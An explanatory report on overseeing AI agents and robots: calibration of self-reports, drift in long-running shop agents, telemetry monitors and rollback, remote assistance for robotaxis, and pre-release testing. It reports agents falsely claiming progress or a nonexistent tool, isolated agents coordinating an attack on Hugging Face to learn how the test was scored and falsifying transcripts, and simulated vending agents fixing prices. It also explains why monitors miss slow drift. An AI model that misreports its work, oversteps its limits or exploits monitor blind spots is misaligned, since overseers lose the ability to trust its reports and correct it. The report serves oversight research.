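In another run, the model's task was to find some bread, eat it, and then lie down. The model picked up the bread, which counted as progress because it had to hold the bread to eat it. A disturbance then made the bread fall. The model should have reported a setback, but it reported progress with 88% confidence and gave its empty hand as evidence that it had eaten.

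The bread was clearly visible on the floor and the hunger level had not changed, both of which contradicted this. A supervisor who read only the report would have thought the main goal was complete and expected the agent to lie down next. A short program that compared hunger before and after the step would have caught the mistake without having to interpret the image. Yang and colleagues recommend checking each condition of a task this way, including conditions that the agent met earlier.

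Agents can also fail to report setbacks. DeepSeek's model noted that mopping had failed and reported "no change" with 99% confidence, although it had dropped the mop. Mistakes like these can affect later forecasts. When a model changed its forecast after falsely reporting progress, its estimate of final completion rose by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27 points.

### What the confidence figures are good for

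A model's confidence can be far too high and still help distinguish correct reports from incorrect ones, for example if it gives 96% for correct reports and 85% for incorrect ones. AUROC measures this as the probability that a correct report has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Across all runs, it was above 0.5, the level expected by chance, for every model and type of report. The table gives AUROC within single runs, averaged over runs, which is a more demanding comparison. It also gives the calibration error for reports about single steps, before and after a simple correction.

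| Model | AUROC, overall progress | AUROC, last step | Calibration error, last step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.80 | 0.69 | 27.9 → 7.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.95 | 0.82 | 5.6 → 2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.85 | 0.75 | 9.1 → 4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 9.2 → 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 11.1 → 3.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.56 | 0.50 | 20.4 → 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 30.3 → 6.5 |
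| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.70 | 0.57 | 11.5 → 2.6 |

The correction replaces a reported confidence q with

q̃ = σ(a · ln(q / (1 − q)) + b),

where σ is the same function as in SAFE's score, and a and b come from earlier reports whose correctness is known. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.5, for example, 96% becomes 75% and 88% becomes 62%. The order of the reports stays the same, so the correction makes the numbers more honest without making them better at picking out mistakes.

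Gemini's corrected error is almost zero because the correction gives nearly every report about the same confidence, close to the model's average accuracy. That confidence is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide which step to check. With Terra, a supervisor of many robots could look first at the runs where confidence in overall progress has dropped. A company that wants to rely on self-reports should therefore test the specific model. Price and reputation are weak guides, since Terra and Haiku judged their progress better than Sol and Sonnet, which their makers rank higher.

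For all eight models, reports of "no change" were more accurate than reports of progress. A supervisor can therefore trust a report of "no change" more than a report of success, although it can miss a setback, as with the dropped mop. Supervisors should check reports of success independently before any step that is hard to undo, ideally with a sensor or reading that the agent did not use.

These tests used named commands and one image per round. A policy that only outputs motion would need another model to write its progress reports, and nobody has shown that the same error rates apply to those reports. The correction for overconfidence also has to come from runs in which someone has checked what happened, and a robot has no such runs when it first arrives in a new kitchen.

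## Monitoring agents that run for days or weeks

An agent that works for months can go badly wrong without taking any single step that deserves an alarm. Suppose an agent running a shop sells candles that cost it 70% of their starting price. Customers like discounts, so it cuts the price by 0.5% a day. A reviewer checking any one day would see a trivial change, but after 72 days the price is below cost, and after 100 days it is 39% lower than at the start.

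Researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its original purpose *drift*. It can happen to agents with or without bodies. For example, a household robot might put the bleach back on a slightly lower shelf every few weeks because lower shelves are easier to reach, until the bleach is within a child's reach.

### What length changes

In a long run, a mistake and its effects can be weeks apart. If the shop's agent saves a wrong delivery address in week one, the shelves may not be empty until week three, thousands of steps later. Tracing a failure is hard even in shorter runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) cites earlier research on teams of software agents in which the tracing method identified the responsible step only 14.2% of the time. *AgentChaosBench* (Vaughan, 2026), a blog post about the test of the same name, reports that frontier models correctly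 classified the type of fault from a run's records barely a quarter of the time.

The agent's memory also changes during a long run. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a run outgrows the window, the software around the model drops the oldest messages, replaces them with a summary, or moves them to notes that the agent can look up. A summary may keep "customers like discounts" but lose "never sell below cost", and without that rule the agent can't tell that its behavior has drifted.

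Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggests in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) that Mona forgets past orders once they leave the context window.

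Luna, the agent that runs Andon's shop in San Francisco, wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the policy was still in Luna's stored notes, and that Luna acted on it after Andon Labs staff told it to search for its own rules. More storage would not fully solve this retrieval problem, since an agent that has forgotten a rule has no reason to look for it.

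Finally, the record becomes too long to read. In Andon's simulation Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending business for a simulated year, which takes many millions of tokens according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Ten million tokens are roughly 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 500 hours to read them, or more than twelve working weeks. An AI reviewer reads much faster, but its context window limits how much it can read at once.

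### Reading the record in pieces

The simplest method is to check every step as it happens. This can stop a bad payment before it goes through, but false alarms add up over thousands of steps, and a check on one day's candle price will always pass.

A reviewer that reads several steps at once can compare neighbouring ones. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company monitored seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of technology companies. AI reviewers read the agents' messages in real time, in short overlapping windows to save money. If each window held 100 messages and shared 20 with the next, two messages up to 20 apart would always appear together in some window, but two messages 100 or more apart never would. The overlap would raise the reading cost by a quarter. A longer overlap would cost more and still not put a policy in the same window as a violation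 months later.

Andon Labs acknowledges that these reviewers often lack the context to judge whether an agent is telling the truth. It therefore also periodically exports the whole history and gives it to a reasoning model in the largest chunks the model can take. This can reveal problems that develop slowly, but only after they have occurred.

A reviewer can see some kinds of drift in any short stretch of an agent's log, without knowing the earlier history. Andon's agents tended to use increasingly grandiose language over time, as they read their own messages and each other's. In one office, the agent acting as chief executive called a delay in paying refunds a "nuclear" crisis and filled its task list with practically meaningless entries. In extreme cases, such agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

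An alternative that takes less effort is a summary at fixed intervals, such as one page a day. An agent that misjudges its own progress will repeat the mistake in its summary, so a separate program should at least supply the figures for cash, stock and unfilled orders. Andon Labs asks its agents in a daily message to reflect on their goals and actions. It also gives them a notebook, tells them it is private, and monitors what they write there. This monitoring may reveal aims that an agent leaves out of its public messages, though probably only until agents learn to expect it.

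### Searching thousands of transcripts

When there are many long runs, reviewers need to find the few passages worth reading. Two tools for this are Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Reviewers usually split the transcripts into pieces and have a language model answer the same question about each, such as whether the agent reported something its tools had not shown. Software can then group similar answers, and a person reads examples from each group.

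The reviewer should also read some pieces that the model did not flag. Suppose the model flags 300 of 10,000 pieces, and the reviewer reads 50 of those and finds that 40 are real cases. Then about 240 of the 300 are probably real. If the reviewer also reads 200 unflagged pieces and finds one real case, the model probably missed about 50 among the 9,700 it did not flag. That estimate is very rough because it rests on a single case, but without the sample the reviewer could not estimate how many cases the model missed.

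The largest public example of this kind of work is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It examined a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR used the agents' messages and reasoning to establish that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other, that about 700 joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

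METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had about 1,300 very long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and spent about $400,000 on model use, including experiments. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and their data omitted some relevant activity. Few operators could afford such an investigation for an unprofitable shop.

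### Comparing the present with the start

Drift is easier to detect if the monitor keeps the original goal and starting values where the agent cannot change them. For a quantity x, a step-by-step check measures xₜ − xₜ₋₁, while a comparison with the start measures xₜ − x₀. On day 100, the first difference is about half a percent of the candle's price, and the second is 39% of the starting price. Comparing with the start takes little work and does not require anyone to read the records from the days in between.

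Monitoring a long-running agent is difficult because the agent should change some things, such as prices in a shop it runs, so the operator has to decide what must stay fixed. For the shop, a minimum margin on each product is a better reference than the original price. For goals that no number captures, an AI reviewer can receive the original instructions and the agent's current plan, and judge whether the plan still serves them. In Dubey's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all 21 cases in which an agent's goal had changed, but only 18% of cases in which the agent had received corrupted information. The goal changes were abrupt, so the tests provide little evidence about how well it would recognise slow ones.

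The original goal is also useful to the agent. Andon Labs found that its vending agents tended to put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that reminding them of the profit goal helped counteract this tendency.

### Monitors that cost almost nothing

Dubey points out that having a second language model judge every step can cost more than running the agent. His alternative uses *telemetry*, measurements that the surrounding software collects at each step. The basic version describes each step with 43 numbers covering the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action, including its type, how long it took and whether a tool returned an error.

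A small network trained only on healthy runs predicts each step's numbers from those of earlier steps, and a larger prediction error means a more surprising step. The monitor keeps separate cumulative sum (CUSUM) totals for text, uncertainty and actions, and each step adds its surprise minus an allowance for normal variation. An alarm sounds when any total exceeds a threshold set from healthy runs. The calculation takes less than a millisecond per step.

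The design suits long runs in one respect, because it can accumulate evidence. The monitor's detection rate was higher than that of a simpler detector without memory by 9 percentage points when a run ended within three steps of a fault, and by 40 points when at least nine steps followed the fault.

But every monitor of this type that Dubey tested failed to detect slow drift. If the agent changes a little at a time, each step is easy to predict from the last. With a surprise of 0.2 per step and an allowance of 0.5, the total stays at zero no matter how far the agent drifts from its goal.

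The detection rate that has circulated for this monitor is also misleading. The abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* posted on Hugging Face in August 2026 reports that the monitor caught 71% of failures across 2,823 agent runs at a 5% false-alarm budget. According to the full paper, the 71% figure comes from a simulator that writes the telemetry directly, without a language model. Dubey states that the paper bases no claim about real use on this figure.

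The results were weaker on real runs. In one comparison, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms in 11 of 63 successful runs (17%). A simple program that recomputed the agent's reported total from its tool results caught 60% of the same failures with no false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Dubey wrote these checks after inspecting failures in the same runs, so a later set of 120 runs is a fairer test. The two checks together caught 93% of failures in that set, again with no false alarms.

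These checks worked because the tasks had a total to recompute and a known list of required calls. Nobody can write such a check for choosing good stock, but similar checks would suit other parts of a shop's work well, such as invoices.

The monitor also has to be recalibrated for each agent. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and applied it to another, its AUROC was 0.53 and it raised alarms in 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, the AUROC was 0.89. An operator who upgrades the model during a year-long run would therefore need to recalibrate the monitor on new healthy runs before trusting its alarms again.

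Collecting healthy runs may be difficult early on. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) argues that faults in how the parts fit together dominate in new agent systems and can hide the errors that monitors look for. For instance, an agent that orders too much bread may be reasoning correctly from a stock database that failed to register deliveries.

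### Rolling back a software agent

Dubey's most useful result is a way to repair failed runs. When a check finds an error, the software restores the conversation to the last step where the agent gathered facts, tells the agent which check failed but not the right answer, and lets it continue. This recovered 45% of 55 failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again from the same point. Across all 120 runs in the test, success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run.

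Supplying the details of the error, which often included the correct total, recovered only 36%. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to come from giving the agent the answer. Rollback also has limits in software, because an agent that retries a broken tool gets the same bad result. The 45% applies to failures that the fixed checks had flagged, so it cannot be combined with the 71% from the simulator.

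The agents in these tests mostly looked things up and calculated, so restoring the conversation was enough. An agent that changes files needs to restore the files as well. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a system that does this while setting up the software a program needs. It works in blocks and saves a checkpoint after each block that passes its tests. If a block fails, the agent first tries to repair it from the last checkpoint. If the evidence suggests an earlier block caused the failure, the system goes back further and discards only the suspect part of the work.

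### Why a robot cannot roll back

A complete rollback to step k restores both the agent's memory mₖ and the environment Eₖ. This is possible when the environment consists of computer files, which can be copied exactly, but not when it is a kitchen. If a robot drops a glass at step 50 and its software returns to step 40, its memory will again contain an intact glass on the table while the pieces lie on the floor, making its memory of the room less accurate than before the rollback.

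Running the movements in reverse doesn't help either. The arm can return to where it was, but the glass will still be broken and the water will still be on the floor. The robot needs to look again, correct its memory to match the room, and make a new plan, which might be to keep people away from the glass and call someone. Some mistakes can be undone by a second action. For example, the robot can move a knife from the toy box back to its drawer, as long as no child has found it in the meantime.

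Agents without bodies face the same problem once their actions reach other people. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) relays Andon's account of an agent, Mona, that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Restoring Mona's memory to the moment before the order would have erased its knowledge of the eggs without removing them, and it might have ordered another 120.

### Who noticed what went wrong

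The table shows four failures in Andon's businesses. The first two come from the company's 2025 safety report, the third from Willison and the last from Stan.

| Business | What went wrong | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Office vending machine | Agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 during a sale | An adviser warned about the finances; some orders were still pending |
| Office vending machine | Agent claimed to use a purchasing tool that did not exist | An Andon employee, by questioning it |
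| Stockholm café | Agent ordered 120 eggs without a stove | Café staff, in the first week of inventory |
| San Francisco shop | Agent forgot its attendance policy | Andon staff, months after the agent wrote it |

A person noticed the problem in every case. Anyone in the kitchen could see the eggs, but the forgotten policy took months to notice because no single late shift revealed it. The list probably overstates how well people catch failures, since failures that nobody noticed don't get into reports.

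The fake purchasing tool also shows why it is risky to ask an agent about its own work. When questioned several times, the agent, which ran on GPT-5, gave a name for the tool, a list of its inputs and an explanation of why nobody else could see it. Checking the list of tools that the software had given the agent would have shown in seconds that the tool did not exist.

### Checking the till

The most dependable way to check a long run is often to measure its real-world result without the agent's help. For a business, the obvious measure is money, but the conclusion depends on which figure the monitor uses and when. The Stockholm café took in more than $4,000 in its first fourteen days, which PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* treated as a success. By mid-May 2026, sales had reached $5,700, but the café had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, according to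 Landymore.

Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that in June a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of the initial 300,000 (about $28,000), a loss of 93.8% in under three months. The two accounts give different starting budgets, but both show a steep fall. In May, Andon Labs hoped that set-up costs explained the early losses, which was reasonable at the time but explains the November figures less well. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in.

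These losses do not measure the agent's ability very precisely, because many cafés run by people also fail and Andon Labs had no second café for comparison. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early version of the company's office shop, run by a modified Claude, which lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. The shop became profitable with newer models and better tools, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained.

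A healthy bank balance can also hide misconduct. In a Vending-Bench test reported in August 2026, three models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Someone also has to read the agents' emails, because checking only the bank account would not have revealed the price fixing.

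A household robot's closest equivalent to a bank balance is a short list of conditions that a separate camera or a person checks every evening, such as whether the knives are in the latched drawer and the bleach is above 1.4 metres. The check would catch the bleach on the first evening it was too low, even if the last move was small.

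## Human supervisors and what happens after an alarm

When the evening check finds the bleach on a low shelf, nothing is moving and a parent can put it back. An alarm during a run is harder to handle, because the robot or car still has to do something next.

### Six responses and what each one needs

| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Modify the action | A safe action close to the proposed one | The robot ends up in a position its policy can't handle |
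| Block the action | A situation in which waiting is harmless | The robot waits in someone's way |
| Stop | Enough room, grip and balance | A car halts in a traffic lane |
| Retreat | A clear path back | Someone has stepped into the path |
| Switch controller | A simpler controller that can cope from here | The switch comes too late |
| Ask a person | A connection, a free person and a safe way to wait | The answer is late or wrong |

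A machine that asks a person for help also needs one of the other five responses, because it has to do something until the answer arrives. A car moving at 15 m/s, for example, travels 150 metres during a ten-second wait.

### When stopping is dangerous

Pressing the red emergency button on a robot arm bolted to the floor cuts the power and stops the arm. A humanoid needs power to balance, so the same button makes it collapse, possibly onto someone. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* describes the usual alternative, in which the robot first moves to a neutral pose, such as standing with its arms at its sides, and people then attach a harness and switch it off. The neutral pose can still be risky if the floor is slippery, people are nearby or the robot is holding something.

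Researchers at the institute and at Siemens used simulations to work out when a humanoid can stop safely. Their monitor, PRISM, warns an operator when the robot may no longer be able to do so. The operator can then move the robot away from a crowded conveyor belt before there is an emergency.

Suppose an alarm sounds while a household robot is holding a pan of hot oil. The safest response is probably to put the pan down on a clear, stable surface. Cutting the power would drop the pan, and lowering the arms to the robot's sides would spill the oil. Freezing is better, but someone could bump into the robot. Putting the pan down takes skill, though, and the alarm is a reason to doubt the policy that has to do it.

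When a self-driving car can't continue its trip, engineers aim for a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify for the level of automation its maker claims.

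Where a car stops also affects how much work it leaves for people. When hail hit Beijing in September 2025, the Chinese company Pony.ai's robotaxis pulled over to the side of the road, out of the way. In *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job*, Wong describes a remote worker who spent several hours that afternoon checking that each car had stopped safely and phoning the passengers.

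### Remote driving and remote assistance

In *remote driving*, a person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network. In *remote assistance*, a person gives the car information or advice, and its software decides how to move. Remote driving is much more sensitive to delay. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 4.5 metres, is enough to make it dangerous. In remote assistance, a stopped car can wait while a person checks whether a road is closed.

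In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. Only Tesla reported that its staff may drive cars remotely, which they may do as a last resort at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo had a tool that could move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

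Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote operator in control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). The cars hit a metal fence at 8 mph, a construction barricade at 9 mph and a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Each time, the operator had taken over after the car got stuck or needed help. The crash rate is unknown because Tesla doesn't disclose how often remote operators drive.

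Remote assistance can also cause a dangerous movement. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026 in which an empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out. The car then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt.

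The agent's answer determined what the car did, even though the agent never touched the controls. All seven companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, and his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reasonably cites this case as grounds for doubt. It also raises the question of whether the agent held a US driving licence, since Waymo employs staff in the Philippines. But this agent worked in Michigan, so the case is not evidence against overseas staff.

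Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the industry's account more broadly. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, he argues that robotaxis will need human drivers for the foreseeable future because machine learning is vulnerable to rare situations with serious consequences.

### What the companies disclosed

The table combines the letters with later answers to Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way and excludes the time a person needs to think.

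| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay (ms) | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140; worst case 500 | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Not given |
| Nuro | United States | 200 | Not given |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given | About 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | 9 hours |
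| Zoox | United States | Worst case 333 | Not given |

Waymo keeps its ratio of staff to vehicles confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, which implies about 43 vehicles per agent. Pony.ai reported 20 vehicles per operator in early 2025 and aimed for 30 by the end of that year, according to the website Human Progress.

Wong reports that Goldman Sachs estimates only six vehicles per remote worker today, rising to 26 by 2035. The gap between this estimate and Waymo's ratio may partly come from different ways of counting workers. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Waymo's 70 posts would then need about 294 employees, roughly one for every ten vehicles. A ratio based on people on duty is therefore not directly comparable to one based on people on the payroll.

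Waymo wrote in its letter that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of them itself before anyone responds. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Some of this information is available for Waymo in the California figures for the third quarter of 2026, when its staff helped stopped cars there about 73 times an hour. If each case took two minutes, that work would occupy between two and three people on average. The other agents presumably handle other cities and other kinds of request, and serve as a reserve for busy periods.

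The companies disclosed least about errors. Markey asked for every crash or near miss that remote staff had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo declined to answer, five weeks after the school bus incident. Tesla skipped the question in its reply, although two of its three remote-driving crashes had already happened. The crashes became public in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports to the federal regulator.

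### Remote workers inside home robots

Much less public information exists about home humanoids. The best known is NEO, which the company 1X began selling in October 2025 for $20,000. If NEO can't do a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides it remotely. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried the robot before its launch, a person with a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Loading three items into a dishwasher took five minutes.

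Like remote driving, this arrangement needs one worker per household robot for the whole session. If 20 households each book half an hour a day, they need ten hours of operator time, more than a full shift. 1X promised that operators would connect only with the owner's approval, which protects privacy but means an operator can't step in if the robot gets into trouble while everyone is out.

### The limits of human attention

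People are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked 25 people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. May Mobility sensibly gives its remote staff a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work, but Mackworth's participants got worse within the first hour.

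Remote assistants mostly avoid this problem because they wait for requests instead of watching a screen for trouble. But each request puts them into a scene they know nothing about. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people short videos of traffic and then asked them to reconstruct the positions of the cars. Accuracy improved with longer videos, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, while estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds, the longest video tested. An assistant who answers within a few seconds may therefore not fully understand the scene.

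Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers supervising an automated car had to take over, and found an average takeover time of 2.7 seconds. The averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without an emergency. Individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were generally slower when they had been reading. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds may still not know what is in the next lane.

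When a car has driven itself reliably for a long time, people become less ready to intervene, even while they are looking at the road. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Of the 76 people, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle even though they saw it. Many had expected the car to avoid it. Reminders to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel did not solve the problem, because the problem was what drivers expected of the car.

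### When a queue forms

One person can supervise many machines if each machine asks for help only when it needs it. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues use conformal prediction to decide when a robot needs help. A language model lists several possible next steps, and a calibrated threshold removes the unlikely ones. The robot acts if one step remains and asks for help if more than one does. For example, two steps may remain if someone asks for "the bowl" when there is a metal one and a plastic one on the table.

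Suppose one person supervises 20 robots, each of which asks for help once an hour, and each request takes two minutes. The person is busy for 40 minutes an hour, or two-thirds of the time. Requests still have to wait, because some arrive close together. If they arrive at random and handling times vary in the way that standard queueing models assume, the average wait is

W = ρs / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of time the person is busy and s is the average handling time.

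| Robots | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

When one person answers requests from 20 robots, the average wait is 4 minutes. Adding seven robots more than quadruples it. False alarms also lengthen the wait, because each one takes up someone's time. If two people share the requests from 40 robots, the average wait falls to 1.6 minutes. Waymo's human agents work from a shared pool of this kind.

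The formula assumes requests are independent, so it fails badly when one event affects every machine. If all 20 robots send requests at once, the last one waits 38 minutes, even though the person's average workload is comfortable.

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

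SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage. The number of cars may be lower. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, and one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that emergency staff once spent 53 minutes on hold.

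Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The average of 43 vehicles per agent was little help in predicting it. A company needs to know how many cars could send requests for help at once, and whether they can wait where they pose no danger.

### Which request to answer first

When requests exceed capacity, supervisors can use a simple rule to decide which to handle first. They divide the harm caused by each minute of delay by the number of minutes the request takes to handle, then start with the highest score. Suppose a car blocking an ambulance causes 10 units of harm a minute and takes five minutes to clear, while a delay in answering a passenger's question about luggage causes 0.5 units a minute and the answer takes one minute. The scores are 2 and 0.5, so the supervisor clears the car first.

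The rule treats each request separately, which can be a mistake on a crowded street. Smith observed that some stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff may have to free one car before another can move. He also suspects that poor sorting of requests can make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would. Waymo has since introduced a system for ranking operational problems but refused to tell the city when it would have more capacity.

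Better allocation of human help can improve the performance of both robots and their supervisors. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), Hoque and colleagues had robots request help when a situation was unfamiliar or the task seemed likely to fail. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. The robots' performance was 80% higher than with the next-best method, and the people's performance in the game was 58% higher.

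In *Fleet-DAgger* (2022), Hoque and colleagues extended the problem to 100 simulated robots that shared a small group of supervisors. They measured the return on human effort, roughly the robots' total reward divided by the amount of help they received. The best method of assigning supervisors achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. But those supervisors were programs, which don't get tired or need ten seconds to understand a scene, and a physical test used only four robot arms and two people. The results are good evidence that the way supervisors are assigned matters, but they don't show that one person can safely look after 50 robots.

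### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The stop must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", so a button that makes a humanoid robot collapse would be unlikely to qualify. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

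The Act doesn't limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a response time. Like the logging duty, these duties start on the same postponed dates and don't apply directly to cars or machinery. Under the EU's machinery law, if an autonomous mobile machine needs a remote supervisor, that person must be able to stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position.

A common objection is that the human supervisor may be there mainly to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame to protect the company and its technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the NTSB also criticised its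 oversight of its drivers. The driver was careless, but the experiments on attention suggest that lapses are predictable when someone has to watch a machine that usually works.

The Act places its duties on the developer and the organisation that uses the system. A company that gives one person too many robots to supervise and too little time has arguably failed to provide effective oversight, whatever mistake that person then makes. Human supervisors can also do things that the machine can't. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

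This reply is convincing only if someone checks whether the supervisors can do their job. A company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the queue, including a school bus with its stop arms out, and publish how often its staff answer correctly and in time.

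## Testing agents before release

Recorded scenes with known answers can test the machine as well as its supervisors. They are usually the cheapest test before release. Later tests are closer to real use, but they cost more and carry more risk.

### From recordings to supervised trials

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Whether the agent recognises objects and hazards | Anything that follows from the agent's own actions |
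| Physics simulator | How thousands of complete runs end, including dangerous ones | Errors in simulated friction, liquids, cloth and people |
| Learned world model | How a policy reacts to scenes that nobody has built | Physics the model has learned wrongly |
| Laboratory robot | Real grip, delay and camera noise | Rare events and hazards too dangerous to stage |
| Supervised trial | Real homes, roads and customers | Failures that the supervisor prevents |

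A physics simulator computes the effect of each action from programmed laws of motion. A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. The policy responds to the predicted images with new commands, and the cycle repeats, generating a video of what would happen.

Developers can also test parts of an agent separately. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe tests in which Google's planning model directs a real robot policy, a simulated one, or a person who steers the robot remotely. If a task fails even when a skilled person carries out the commands, the problem is probably the plan.

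### The true state in a simulator

A simulator has to store the position of every object to compute what happens next, so a short program can check whether a cup is upright or find when it left the robot's gripper. Developers can also repeat a run from exactly the same starting state with one thing changed.

Without this information, scoring takes much more work. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used the simulators' own success checks for simulated runs. For real runs and generated videos, two AI models judged the outcome. The models agreed 90.1% of the time, and an expert decided the cases where they disagreed.

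The simulator's "true state" describes only the simulated world. If the simulated cup has more friction than a real one, the program will correctly report a secure grip that a real robot would not achieve.

### Comparing policies on real robots

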